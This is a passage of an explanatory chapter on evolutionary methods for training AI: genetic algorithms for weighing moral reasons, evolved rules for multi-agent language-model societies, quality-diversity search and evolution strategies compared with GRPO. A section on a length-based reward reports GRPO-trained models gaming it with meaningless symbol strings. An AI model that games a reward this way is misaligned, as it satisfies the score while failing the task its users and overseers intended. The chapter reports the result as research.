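Evolutionary search can improve a model as long as something ranks its variants from better to worse. It does not need the correct answer to any particular case, or a calculation of how a small change in a parameter would alter the result. The ranking comes from a fitness function, which could be a count of correct answers, the outcome of a simulation or a person's preferences among pictures.

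### A genetic algorithm with three weights

Suppose a very small hospital adviser has three weights, each between 0 and 5, for autonomy (a), benefit (b) and harm (h). For every case it calculates

b × benefit − h × harm − a × refusal

where benefit and harm run from 0 to 1, and refusal is 1 if a competent patient refuses and 0 otherwise. It recommends treatment if the total is above zero. An ethics committee has given its verdicts on four invented cases.

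| Case | Benefit | Harm | Refusal | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving transfusion, refused | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1 | Do not treat |
| Painful life-saving operation on an unconscious adult | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | Treat |
| Futile treatment | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | Do not treat |
| Treatment for a minor complaint, refused | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | Do not treat |

A genetic algorithm starts with a population of candidates, in this case four sets of random weights. Each candidate's fitness is the number of verdicts it matches.

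| Candidate | Autonomy | Benefit | Harm | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 |

Candidate 1 would transfuse the patient against her will, because 4 − 0.1 − 1 = 2.9. Candidate 2 respects her refusal but would leave the unconscious adult without an operation, because 1.8 − 2 = −0.2.

Selection keeps candidates 1 and 2 as parents and discards the others. Crossover then mixes the parents' weights. One child might take its autonomy weight from candidate 2 and the other two weights from candidate 1, which gives 3, 4 and 1. Its total for the transfusion is 0.9, so it still gets that case wrong and has a fitness of 3.

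Mutation replaces one randomly chosen weight with a new random value. If the child's autonomy weight changes from 3 to 4.5, its total for the transfusion drops to −0.6 and it matches all four verdicts. About a quarter of possible mutations would have fixed this child, since lowering the benefit weight can work too. The rest would have left it the same or made it worse, and the next round of selection would remove the worse ones. The algorithm repeats these steps until a candidate is good enough or time runs out.

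Gradient descent could not use this fitness function directly. Raising candidate 1's autonomy weight from 1 to 1.1 changes none of its recommendations, so its fitness stays at 3 and the slope is zero. The weight would have to pass 3.9 before any recommendation changed, and a genetic algorithm can make that jump by chance.

Selection here also used only the order of the candidates. If their scores had been 300, 300, 7 and −2, the same two would have become parents. A committee could therefore read all of each candidate's advice and rank the candidates, without agreeing on the correct answer to any case. Some genetic algorithms also need the sizes of the scores, because they choose parents with a probability proportional to fitness.

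Now suppose the committee agreed with the Lithuanian majority and changed its first verdict to "treat". Candidate 1 would match all four verdicts from the start, and the same algorithm would favour an adviser that overrides refusals.

### Fitness from known verdicts

Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024) built a larger version of this adviser in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*. They start from a common philosophical account in which some facts count for or against an action, each with its own weight, and other facts only change those weights. In the transfusion case, the patient's refusal is a reason against treating her. If she was delirious when she refused, her delirium cancels that reason's weight. Philosophers call such a fact an undercutter. Other facts can strengthen or weaken a reason without cancelling it. The program adjusts the weights, adds them up for each option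 and permits the option with the highest total.

Their genetic algorithm kept ten candidates, each a full list of weights between 0 and 5, and ran for 100 generations. Fitness was the number of training cases, out of 200, in which a candidate permitted the same actions as the known verdict. With 50 considerations, the evolved weights gave the right verdict in roughly 90% of 300 new cases. With 100 considerations, accuracy was well above 80%.

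Much of this accuracy came from the program's list of which facts counted for and against each option, rather than from evolution. When the researchers gave every consideration the same weight of 2.5, the program already got 62% to 73% of the cases right, depending on the formula for combining weights. The evolved weights added 22 to 28 percentage points. In a real hospital, experts would have to supply that list, and they might well disagree about it.

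The researchers also replaced the answers to as many as 40% of the training cases with random ones, and accuracy hardly changed. Human errors are less likely to be random, as METHAD's early bias towards treatment showed. The cases were also synthetic, with verdicts that a computer generated from hidden weights, so each case had a correct answer. The experiment shows that a genetic algorithm can recover moral weights if verdicts come from weighing reasons, but nobody has yet tried the method on verdicts from ethicists.

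This is supervised learning with a different optimiser, as it was for METHAD, so disputed labels are still a problem. If all ten ethicists' verdicts count towards fitness, selection by rank favours the majority, however narrow.

### A person as the fitness function

In interactive evolution, a person looks at the candidates and picks the parents, so nobody has to write a formula for fitness. *Biomaker CA* (2023) lets users breed simulated plants this way and notes that users can pursue goals too vague to define formally.

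The best-known example is Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 until about 2016. A small neural network generated each image by turning the position of each point into a colour. A visitor saw 15 images and chose one or more, and the site produced 15 new ones by mutating and crossing the networks behind the chosen images. *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (2017) likens this to breeding livestock. Visitors could publish images they liked for others to continue from, and they published about 10,000, including recognisable skulls, butterflies and cars.

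Nobody had set out to make most of these images, and that seems to have helped. In *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012), Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley made images such as the skull and the butterfly the explicit goal. The same evolutionary algorithm, now with similarity to the target as its fitness, could not find them again, probably because the ancestors of a good image often look nothing like it. One of Picbreeder's cars descends from a face, an eye and a frog, and a fitness function that measured resemblance to a car would have discarded all three.

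Human selection is slow and tiring, however. A typical Picbreeder session lasted a little over 20 generations, or about 300 images, and pictures are unusually quick to judge. Someone evolving a hospital adviser might have to compare 15 candidates on 20 cases each, which means reading 300 pieces of advice per generation, or 6,000 over 20 generations.

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to replace the visitors with AI models that can interpret images. At first the models published an image quickly and ended the session, so the researchers made them continue for 20 generations. The resulting collection was less varied and evocative than the human one, and the models moved between subjects in smaller steps. Replacing the models' choices with random ones barely changed measured diversity, although the images resembled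 recognisable objects slightly less. Diversity rose when the researchers gave the models 100 or 1,000 invented personalities, but some of the additional images were nondescript or noisy.

In the transfusion case, if a surgeon, a patients' advocate and a language model each bred an adviser from the same starting population, they would probably end up with different advisers.

### A society in a simulation

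Fitness can also come from measuring what happens when candidates act in a simulated world. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) evolved written rules for a group of six language-model agents. The search changed only the text of the rules and left the language model's parameters fixed.

The six agents are split into two teams on a grid of 36 squares. One team needs wood to build a shelter, and the other needs stone and gems to build a market. In each of 40 turns, an agent can take one action, such as moving, gathering, depositing materials, sending a message, stealing or attacking. Every ten turns an overseer eliminates the agent that has deposited the least, so four of the six are gone by the end however well they behave.

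The fitness of a constitution is

S = max(0, 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C)

P is productivity, the average completion of the two projects. V is the share of agents still alive at the end, and C is conflict, the number of thefts and attacks divided by ten and capped at 1. Since V cannot exceed one third, the highest possible score is 0.6.

The search kept three separate populations of ten constitutions and moved the best ones between them every five rounds. To mutate a constitution, a language model received it along with its score, productivity and conflict rate, and rewrote the rules to improve them. After 30 rounds, the researchers compared the best result with three other constitutions, running each ten times.

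| Constitution | Productivity | Survival | Conflict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage rivals, hoard resources, protect yourself | 26% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 30% | 33% | 0% | 0.249 |
| Written by the model Claude 4.5 Opus | 51% | 33% | 9% | 0.332 |
| Evolved | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.556 |

The evolved constitution has seven rules in strict order of priority. The first requires agents to immediately deposit any material their team needs. Agents told to be helpful and honest used 62% of their actions on communication and sharing, compared with 0.9% under the evolved rules. Each message takes a whole turn in this game, so talking leaves fewer turns for other actions. Communication might be much more useful in a world where agents can talk and work at the same time.

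The comparison with Claude's constitution is less informative than it looks. Kumar, Saito and colleagues say that Claude knew the objective, but the prompt they print omits the formula for the score and describes the game as having no explicit winner. The model that rewrote the rules during evolution received the score after every attempt. Some of the gap between 0.332 and 0.556 may therefore come from this feedback and the repeated attempts.

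### What the numbers 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 decide

One additional survivor out of six raises the score by 0.3/6, or 0.05, as does a rise in productivity of ten percentage points. An agent's survival therefore counts as much as a tenth of the building work. Each theft or attack lowers the score by 0.02, so one survivor offsets two and a half of them. Thefts and attacks beyond the first ten don't lower the score any further.

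Suppose one constitution achieves 95% productivity with one survivor, and another achieves 80% with two, both without conflict. With the published weights, the first scores 0.525 and the second 0.500, so evolution would favour the first. If productivity and survival each had a weight of 0.4, the scores would be 0.447 and 0.453, and evolution would favour the second.

Kumar, Saito and colleagues checked 27 combinations of weights close to their own. The evolved constitution always ranked above the "helpful, harmless, honest" one, which always ranked above sabotage. The evolved constitution did at least as well as the others on all three measures, so no set of positive weights could have moved it from first place. Rerunning the evolution with different weights would be more informative, because it might produce different rules.

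The researchers justify the weights with moral philosophy, connecting productivity with utilitarianism and survival with Rawls's concern for the worst-off. But V only counts how many agents remain, so an agent that everyone else exploits adds as much to the score as any other survivor. The evolved rule against aggression shows how closely the search followed the formula. It forbids attacks except in self-defence, and the reason given is "Minimizing conflict protects score."

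A simulated hospital would need the same kind of formula. As with the weighted moral theories in reinforcement learning, the engineer's weights on survival and consent would determine, before any simulation ran, whether the evolved rules favoured transfusing.

Fitness can also measure conformity to a norm. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Evolutionary Agent, a system in which agents that follow their virtual society's norms more closely are more likely to reproduce. Their strategies spread and gradually become new norms. If most doctors in such a society overrode patients' refusals, the search would eliminate the doctors who respected those refusals.

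### When the incentives change

Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, compared evolved rules with rules the agents made themselves. In their public goods game, each of six players receives ten tokens a round and decides how many to put into a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally. A player who contributes ten tokens gets only 2.5 back from them, but if everyone contributes all ten, everyone ends up with 15. Players can also spend a token to punish someone.

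In one version, the agents started without rules and voted on amendments every ten rounds. In another, they followed a constitution evolved beforehand, whose rules were to contribute everything and punish anyone who did not. The evolved rules scored 0.472 on a similar stability measure, compared with 0.376 for the rules the agents voted in. Over 30 runs in three different games, the voting agents never proposed punishment. Niranjani and colleagues think that a self-governing group is reluctant to punish its own members. But all the agents ran on the same language model, so the reluctance may be specific to that model.

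The researchers then lowered the multiplier to 0.75, so every ten tokens in the pool became 7.5 and cooperation destroyed value. The evolved constitution still made everyone contribute. It scored 0.477, below both the agents' own rules (0.536) and no rules (0.513). The agents who deliberated over their own rules could see the new multiplier and adapt to it.

Hospital rules could go out of date in the same way. In a simulation of Jehovah's Witnesses based on records from before September 2026, "assume that a Witness refuses red cells" might have scored well as a rule of thumb for emergencies. Now that the organisation has changed its policy, the same rule could lead to a patient's death.

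### Constitutions that compete

In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026) evolved two constitutions against each other. Three players began as generous cooperators and three as free-riders who contributed little and sent misleading messages. Over 30 generations, the cooperators' score rose from 0.370 to 0.777 and the free-riders' from 0.177 to 0.782. Both sides gained because they shared one pool. The free-riders had to contribute something to avoid punishment, and the cooperators had to punish to keep contributions high. The two scores met at about the same level with three other pool multipliers between 1.2 and 3.

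The grid world gave a different result. The researchers gave each side a fitness that counted its own productivity, its own survival and fights among its own members. One side began with rules for sabotage, but hostility earned nothing under this fitness function, and that side evolved into a second productive group that mostly left the other side alone. The correlation between the two sides' scores was only 0.088. Rivalry appeared when the researchers changed the fitness to a side's own score minus its opponent's.

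Noise in the fitness scores also affected the results. In another experiment, the attackers' fitness was 1 minus the defenders' score. When the researchers tested each constitution in two simulations, fitness peaked at 0.871 and then fell to 0.508 by the last generation, as the attackers' rules drifted back towards productive work. With five simulations per constitution, fitness ended at 0.825. A mediocre constitution can get a high average from two runs by luck, and selection then keeps it. Opinions of a hospital adviser from two committee members would probably be at least as noisy.

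### Keeping more than one answer

An ordinary genetic algorithm converges on one kind of candidate, because the descendants of the fittest gradually replace the rest. If advisers that respect refusals score slightly higher, those that would transfuse despite a refusal disappear. Several methods prevent this by selecting candidates that differ from the others.

Novelty search ignores quality. It scores a candidate by its average distance from its nearest neighbours in the current population and an archive of earlier finds. Suppose three advisers recommend treatment in 9, 10 and 11 of 20 cases, and a fourth does so in only 2. Using the two nearest neighbours, the adviser with 10 has a novelty of 1 and the adviser with 2 has a novelty of 7.5, so the outlier survives. Keeping outliers helps the search get past dead ends, for the same reason that Picbreeder's frog could lead to a car. But an adviser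 can also score highly by giving harmful advice that no other adviser gives.

MAP-Elites adds quality back in. Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced it in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). The engineer chooses a few features and divides their possible values into a grid. The algorithm picks a candidate from the grid at random, mutates it, measures its quality and features, and finds the cell where it belongs. The newcomer stays if the cell is empty or if it beats the current occupant. The aim is to maximise

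Σ (quality of the best candidate in cell i)

over all the cells. This is the basic form of quality-diversity search.

For the hospital adviser, one feature might be how many of ten competent refusals it respects. An adviser that respects nine and scores 0.7 for the quality of its reasoning can't displace one that respects only one and scores 0.6, because they occupy different cells. The grid would eventually hold the best available case for each position. The average rubric scores in the moral-reasoning experiment could not measure this kind of variety. If the engineer had chosen the length of the advice as the feature instead, the grid would hold short, medium and long answers that might all recommend the same thing.

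So the choice of features decides which disagreements survive. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, let people's sense of similarity determine the features. A person sees three items and says whether the second or the third is more like the first. If they choose the second, training reduces

max(0, m + D(1, 2) − D(1, 3))

where D is the distance between two items on the learned features. The error reaches zero once the third item is farther from the first than the second is, by at least the margin m. The learned features then become the axes of the grid.

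They tested this on an image generator. To save labour, they used one model, trained on earlier human judgements, to compare images for similarity and another to score how well each image matched the prompt. In a blind study, 50 participants preferred the varied set in 58.4% of judgements and the generator's own highest-scoring images in 31.9%, and could not decide in the rest.

Similarity is harder to define for moral advice. Suppose a short draft and a long draft both respect the refusal, while another short draft recommends transfusion. Someone who judges the two short drafts most alike would teach the search to preserve different lengths rather than different conclusions.

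*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) uses a language model to write new texts by imitating earlier ones, judge their quality and sort them into kinds. To rate a story about a spy and a politician, for example, the researchers asked the model whether the story was good and used the probability of "yes" as the score. They asked in the same way whether it was a romance or a horror story. Human readers agreed with the model about the kind of text 83% of the time.

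By the model's own ratings, this method produced much better collections than simpler ones. Human readers saw less of a difference, giving its collections a combined score for quality and diversity of 0.772, compared with 0.767 for sampling repeatedly from one fixed prompt. They rated the individual texts from the fixed prompt slightly higher. The researchers suspect that some texts received near-perfect scores because of weaknesses in the judging model. Variety outside the chosen features sometimes suffered. When the researchers asked for stories with either a heroic spy or a heroic politician, many concentrated on the hero and neglected the interaction between the two characters.

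### Pareto fronts

Quality can be scored on several measures. The constitution experiments added the scores up with fixed weights, but an engineer can also keep them separate. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The candidates that no other candidate dominates form the Pareto front. Here are four invented hospital advisers.

| Adviser | Patient welfare | Respect for autonomy | On the front? |
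|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.9 | 0.3 | Yes |
| X | 0.6 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Y | 0.3 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Z | 0.5 | 0.6 | No, X is better on both |

The search can discard Z without weighing welfare against autonomy. It keeps the other three because it has no basis for ranking them.

*EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) applies this idea to a language model with seven billion parameters. Evolving all of them would take a lot of computation, so EvoPref leaves the model unchanged and evolves adapters, small sets of additional parameters that alter its behaviour. A population of 32 adapters evolves for 50 generations, and each adapter is scored separately for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. The selection method, NSGA-II, favours adapters that few others dominate and, among equals, those whose scores are unlike any other adapter's. A separate archive divides each score into ten bands and keeps at most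 one adapter in each of the resulting 1,000 cells.

The EvoPref paper compared its method with several gradient methods that had the same computing budget, and repeated every experiment 30 times. The strongest gradient method was ORPO, which is related to DPO.

| Measure | EvoPref | ORPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preference coverage (share of 50 groups of prompts with accuracy above 60%) | 82.5% | 70.0% |
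| Collapse (share of prompts whose answers follow nearly the same template) | 11.0% | 20.6% |
| Quality on RewardBench, a test of agreement with preferred answers | 75.5% | 75.0% |

Diversity therefore rose considerably with almost no change in quality. Most of this gain depended on the parts of the method that protect diversity, rather than on evolution alone. When the researchers removed the preference for uncrowded regions, coverage fell to 70.0%, exactly ORPO's level. Without the archive, it fell to 71.2%. An evolution strategy that optimised a single weighted score reached 72.5%. The comparison may also favour EvoPref because each run produces more than 100 models, while a run of ORPO produces one. Guo and colleagues do not make clear whether the coverage figure describes a single adapter or the whole collection.

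No person judged any of the adapters during the search. The helpfulness scores came from a reward model that others had trained on human preferences. The harmlessness scores came from Llama Guard, a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe, and the honesty scores came from 100 questions with known answers. The search therefore still depended indirectly on human comparisons and labels. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that these measures capture good behaviour imperfectly and that human evaluation would strengthen their claims.

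Some of the final tests also overlapped with the fitness function. Llama Guard judged safety in both the search and the final test, and the final honesty test included the 100 questions from the search. The gradient methods had not trained against either measure, so EvoPref's advantage on safety (91.2% of responses safe, compared with 89.7% for ORPO) is weaker evidence than its advantage on diversity.

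The scores for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty don't measure respect for a patient's refusal, so two adapters that gave opposite advice about the transfusion could score the same on all three. They would then belong in the same cell of the archive, and each cell holds only one adapter. To preserve both doctors' views, the engineer would have to add a measure on which the two adapters differ.

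### Who chooses among the survivors?

EvoPref's archives held 187 adapters on average. About a third leaned towards helpfulness, somewhat fewer towards safety, and the rest were balanced. Guo and colleagues suggest that whoever deploys the model should choose an adapter that suits its purpose. As an example, they picked the adapter with the highest harmlessness score among those they considered helpful enough. It gave safe responses 93.8% of the time.

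Choosing a point on the front sets the weights the search left open. Suppose a hospital picks the adviser with the highest weighted average of welfare and autonomy. In the table above, it picks W if welfare has more than 57% of the weight, Y if welfare has less than 40%, and X in between. A hospital that chooses Y without calculating an average has in effect given welfare less than 40% of the weight, perhaps without discussing the number.

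There is a good argument for making this choice after training. Before training, an ethics committee would have to say in the abstract how much welfare it would give up for autonomy, and few people know. Afterwards, it can compare what W, X and Y recommend for the same patient and see what each gives up. It can also change its mind without retraining anything. But the committee can choose only from the options that the fitness function and the features have preserved, and reading the advice of 187 models takes time that a hospital may not have.

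The choice could also vary from case to case. Guo and colleagues propose using cautious adapters for sensitive questions and more helpful ones for harmless questions, so someone has to write the rule for telling the questions apart. If the company that trained the models picks one before selling it, the hospital may never learn that there were others.

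## How do evolution strategies compare with reinforcement learning on large models?

EvoPref evolved small adapters and kept its language model's seven billion parameters fixed. An evolution strategy (ES) can change all of a model's parameters, and it maintains a single model instead of a population. At each step, it makes a few dozen slightly altered copies of the model, scores them, moves the model towards the alterations that scored well, and discards the copies. ES needs only a score, so it can use any reward that GRPO can.

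### One step of an evolution strategy

Let θ stand for the model's parameters and F(θ) for its score. Each copy has the parameters θ + σε, where ε is random noise from a standard bell curve, drawn separately for every parameter, and σ sets the size of the noise. ES tries to raise the copies' average score:

J(θ) = average of F(θ + σε)

The gradient comes from the same identity as the policy gradient, with copies of the model in place of answers. The identity requires the slope of a log-probability. For a copy with parameters x, the log-probability is −(x − θ)²/(2σ²) plus a constant. Its slope with respect to θ is (x − θ)/σ², which equals ε/σ. So

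∇J = average of F(θ + σε) × ε/σ

Like the policy gradient, the formula contains the score but not its slope. In practice, engineers standardise the scores as GRPO does. The update is then

new θ = θ + α × (1/N) × Σ zᵢεᵢ

where N is the number of copies, zᵢ is a copy's standardised score, and α is the learning rate, which absorbs the 1/σ. Here is one step for a model with a single parameter and four copies.

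| Perturbation ε | Score | Standardised score z | z × ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| −1 | 0.4 | −1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.63 | 0.32 |

The last column averages 0.79, so a learning rate of 0.1 raises the parameter by 0.079. The two copies with lower values also raise it, because they scored badly.

Evolution strategies randomly change all of a language model's billions of parameters in each copy, but each copy gets only one score. The update therefore also moves parameters that don't affect the score, in the direction of their random changes in the higher-scoring copies.

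### Noise in the parameters or in the answers

GRPO explores by drawing tokens at random from one model. A draft of 400 tokens involves 400 random choices that share one score. ES instead makes random changes to the parameters of each copy of the model before it writes anything. If each copy then always picks its most probable next token, it writes the same draft every time, and any difference between two copies' scores comes from their parameters.

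ES therefore doesn't need to divide credit among tokens, but it does have to divide it among parameters, which are far more numerous. In 2017, Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* that ES could compete with reinforcement learning on video games and simulated robots. They used more than a thousand copies per step to train networks with at most a few million parameters. Many researchers assumed that a model a thousand times larger would need an impossible number of copies.

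In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) found that a population of 30 model variants was enough. In the September 2025 version of the paper, they trained all the parameters of seven language models, the largest with eight billion, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

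ES did best on all seven models. It raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and 21.4 for the better version of GRPO. The number of training examples scored was the same for every method. The team used the same settings for every ES run but tuned the PPO and GRPO settings separately for each model.

The smallest model solved only 0.1% of the puzzles before training. GRPO raised this to 0.5% at best, and ES raised it to 14.4%. Qiu and colleagues suggest that GRPO had almost no successful answers to reinforce, whereas some of the altered copies made by ES could solve puzzles that the original could not. Similarly, if a hospital adviser never recommends respecting a refusal, a small change in its parameters might produce a copy that does.

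### How good was the GRPO?

In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used the same ES method with a different implementation of GRPO. GRPO scored higher in seven of their eight comparisons on Countdown and mathematics, usually by 3 or 4 points. Two of the models appear in both papers, so we can compare their Countdown results.

| Model | ES, Qiu and colleagues | Best GRPO, Qiu and colleagues | ES, Abdi and colleagues | GRPO, Abdi and colleagues |
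|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 37.3% | 14.8% | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 16.8% | 14.5% | 15.2% | 37.6% |

For the Llama model, the two teams got nearly the same accuracy from ES, but GRPO's accuracy was more than twice as high in the second paper. Much of ES's large lead in the first paper was probably due to a weak GRPO baseline, despite the search for good settings. The teams may also have measured accuracy differently, since Abdi and colleagues report the best result from any point in training.

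A third team found evolution strategies and reinforcement learning roughly equal. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on four tasks, with 200 examples per task.

| | Before training | GRPO | ES, 100 steps | ES, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| Mathematics | 61.8% | 68.8% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
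| Chemistry | 63.4% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 76.5% |
| Reading comprehension | 83.7% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 88.1% |
| Estimated computation, relative to GRPO | | 1 | 3.7 | 11.2 |

ES with 300 steps had the highest accuracy in every row, but it used eleven times as much computation as GRPO. With 100 steps, ES was more accurate than GRPO on three of the four tasks and used nearly four times as much computation.

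### A reward for short answers

Qiu and colleagues also tested what each method does with a flawed reward. They trained a Qwen model with seven billion parameters to answer questions briefly, using the reward

R = −|length of the answer − length of the shortest correct answer|

For the prompt "Name one primary color", the reference answer was "Red". The formula only counts characters, so "###" would get a perfect score of 0, while "Blue", which is also correct, would get −1.

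Some GRPO runs exploited this loophole by producing short strings of meaningless symbols. This happened with no KL penalty and with a very weak one, but not with stronger penalties. None of the ES runs did this, although they had no KL penalty. The final reward also varied less across ES runs, with a standard deviation of 0.004 to 0.008, compared with 0.038 to 0.062 for GRPO.

The proposed explanation is that ES raises the average score of many slightly altered copies of a model, so a trick adds little to that average if small parameter changes break it. Suppose a trick scores 1.0, but only one in ten copies can perform it and the rest score 0.3. The average is 0.37, so ES would move toward honest answers that score 0.8 in every copy. But if nine in ten copies can perform the trick, the average is 0.93 and ES would move toward the trick instead. A hospital adviser that gains points by writing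 longer advice is probably exploiting a trick of this second kind, since a slightly altered copy of a long-winded model is likely to be long-winded too.

The evidence that ES resists reward hacking is narrow. It comes from one model, one length-based reward and four runs per setting, and the method's developers ran the test. The finding that ES is more consistent across runs has some outside support. In three repetitions by Hoy and colleagues, Countdown accuracy just after training on that task had a standard deviation of 0.7 points with ES and 4.9 with GRPO.

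### What the model forgets

Training a model on one task can damage its other abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown and repeatedly tested it on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short description. With ES, Countdown accuracy had almost stopped improving after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended roughly 10% below its best level. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. The experiment covered only one model and one existing ability.

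Hoy and colleagues trained their model on the four tasks one after another, with 100 ES steps for each. They then tested it on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, such as those on length and format.

| | Before training | After four tasks with ES | After four tasks with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 77.5% | 73.8% | 78.3% |
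| Following instructions (IFEval) | 79.7% | 81.9% | 78.4% |

General knowledge fell by 3.7 points with ES and rose by 0.8 with GRPO, but ES did better on following instructions. Performance on earlier training tasks also fell with ES. In a single run with a Llama model, Countdown accuracy was 37.4% just after ES training on that task and 20.3% after training on the other three tasks. With GRPO, it rose from 37.8% to 40.3%.

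ES also changed answers unrelated to the training task. Training on mathematics with ES shifted the Qwen model's answers to chemistry questions by a median KL divergence of 0.31, compared with 0.01 for GRPO. A hospital that used ES to improve how an adviser handles refusals would therefore also want to check its advice on drug doses.

### A random walk

After the first task, ES had moved the model's parameters 87 times as far as GRPO had, and after all four tasks, 94 times as far. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the parameters.

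Hoy and colleagues explain this as a random walk. Consider a parameter that has no effect on the score. Its perturbations are unrelated to the standardised scores, so the average of zᵢεᵢ is pure noise with a variance of 1/N. Multiplying by the learning rate makes the variance of one step α²/N. Steps are independent of each other, so their variances add up, and after T steps the parameter's squared change averages α²T/N. If nearly all of the model's d parameters behave like this, then

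expected squared distance = α² × T × d / N

The team used α = 0.00075, N = 30 and a model with 4.02 billion parameters. After 100 steps, the formula gives 0.00075² × 100 × 4.02 billion / 30, or about 7,540. The square root of that is 86.8, and the team measured 87.28. The match is just as close for the later tasks.

| ES steps so far | Predicted distance | Measured distance | Measured distance with GRPO |
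|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86.8 | 87.28 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 122.8 | 122.76 | 1.15 |
| 300 | 150.4 | 149.99 | 1.65 |
| 400 | 173.7 | 173.00 | 1.84 |

The formula has no adjustable constants and does not depend on what the model was learning, so almost all of the movement is noise and only a tiny part of it improves the answers. ES and GRPO also move the model in almost unrelated directions from its starting point. Yet when the researchers blended the two trained models in various proportions, the blends did about as well as either one, as we would expect if most of the difference between them hardly matters for the tasks.

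But Hoy and colleagues found that moving the parameters far enough in random directions damages general abilities in much the same way as ES does. With σ = 0.0015, each perturbed copy that ES scores lies at a distance of about 95 from the model it came from. The first 100 steps moved the model slightly less than that from its starting point, but after 400 steps it was almost twice as far away.

According to the formula, using four times as many copies would halve the distance but require four times as much computation per step. Stopping as soon as the task score levels off would also reduce the distance, with no extra computation.

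### Does drift have to cause forgetting?

Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, dispute the link between distance and forgetting. Their ES models moved 41 to 44 times as far as their GRPO models but mostly kept their abilities on tasks outside the training. They think the model in the HellaSwag experiment had overfitted its 200 training examples. That explanation is compatible with the random-walk account, since a model could both overfit and drift randomly. Their ES models had also drifted less, relative to GRPO, than those of Hoy and colleagues. Ba, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that ES might preserve abilities unevenly over repeated rounds of training.

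They also found that the two methods improve different things. The table gives the percentage of questions that a model answered correctly in one attempt, and the percentage it answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts. The first three rows are averages over six tasks, after training on school mathematics. The last row is an average over four sets of harder mathematics problems.

| Model | Before: 1 attempt / 32 | GRPO: 1 attempt / 32 | ES: 1 attempt / 32 |
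|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 41.0 / 80.2 | 42.9 / 79.9 | 41.5 / 80.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.1 / 78.6 | 47.1 / 77.0 | 45.9 / 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 60.1 / 83.0 | 61.0 / 81.5 | 59.6 / 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5 billion | 47.7 / 77.4 | 52.9 / 78.0 | 49.9 / 78.9 |

In every row, GRPO is better with a single attempt and ES is better with 32 attempts. GRPO tends to concentrate a model's probability on answers that already work, which makes its first attempt more reliable but leaves less variety for later ones. ES made the largest Qwen model's single attempts slightly worse than before training.

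Ba and colleagues attribute the advantage of ES to variety among its copies of the model. Suppose one copy solves a problem 80% of the time and another solves it 20% of the time. If each tries once, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.2 × 0.8, or 84%. A single model that solves the problem 50% of the time has a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts. ES discards the copies, so the final model has this advantage only under certain conditions, which the paper sets out.

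Generating 32 attempts at a mathematics problem is useful because a program can often identify the correct one. A hospital that received 32 drafts about a patient who refuses a blood transfusion would still have to choose between them, though the drafts might at least include the minority's argument.

### Cheaper copies

Gradient training needs a lot of memory because the usual method stores a gradient and two running averages for each parameter it trains, along with intermediate results from the calculation. ES stores none of these. Qiu and colleagues also avoided storing the perturbations by keeping only the seed of the random number generator, which can recreate the same noise. They added the noise layer by layer, tested the model, and then subtracted it. Training therefore took little more memory than using the model.

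Speed was a bigger problem. Graphics processors are fastest when they can use the same numbers in many calculations at once, but every copy in ordinary ES has its own version of every parameter. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, introduced EGGROLL, a method that avoids this. Most of a language model's parameters are in large tables, or matrices. For each matrix, EGGROLL draws one random number aᵢ for every row and one random number bⱼ for every column, and perturbs the entry in row i and column j by σaᵢbⱼ. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million entries, but EGGROLL perturbs them all with only 8,192 random numbers.

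The calculation becomes cheaper as well. If W is the matrix and x is its input, a copy has to compute

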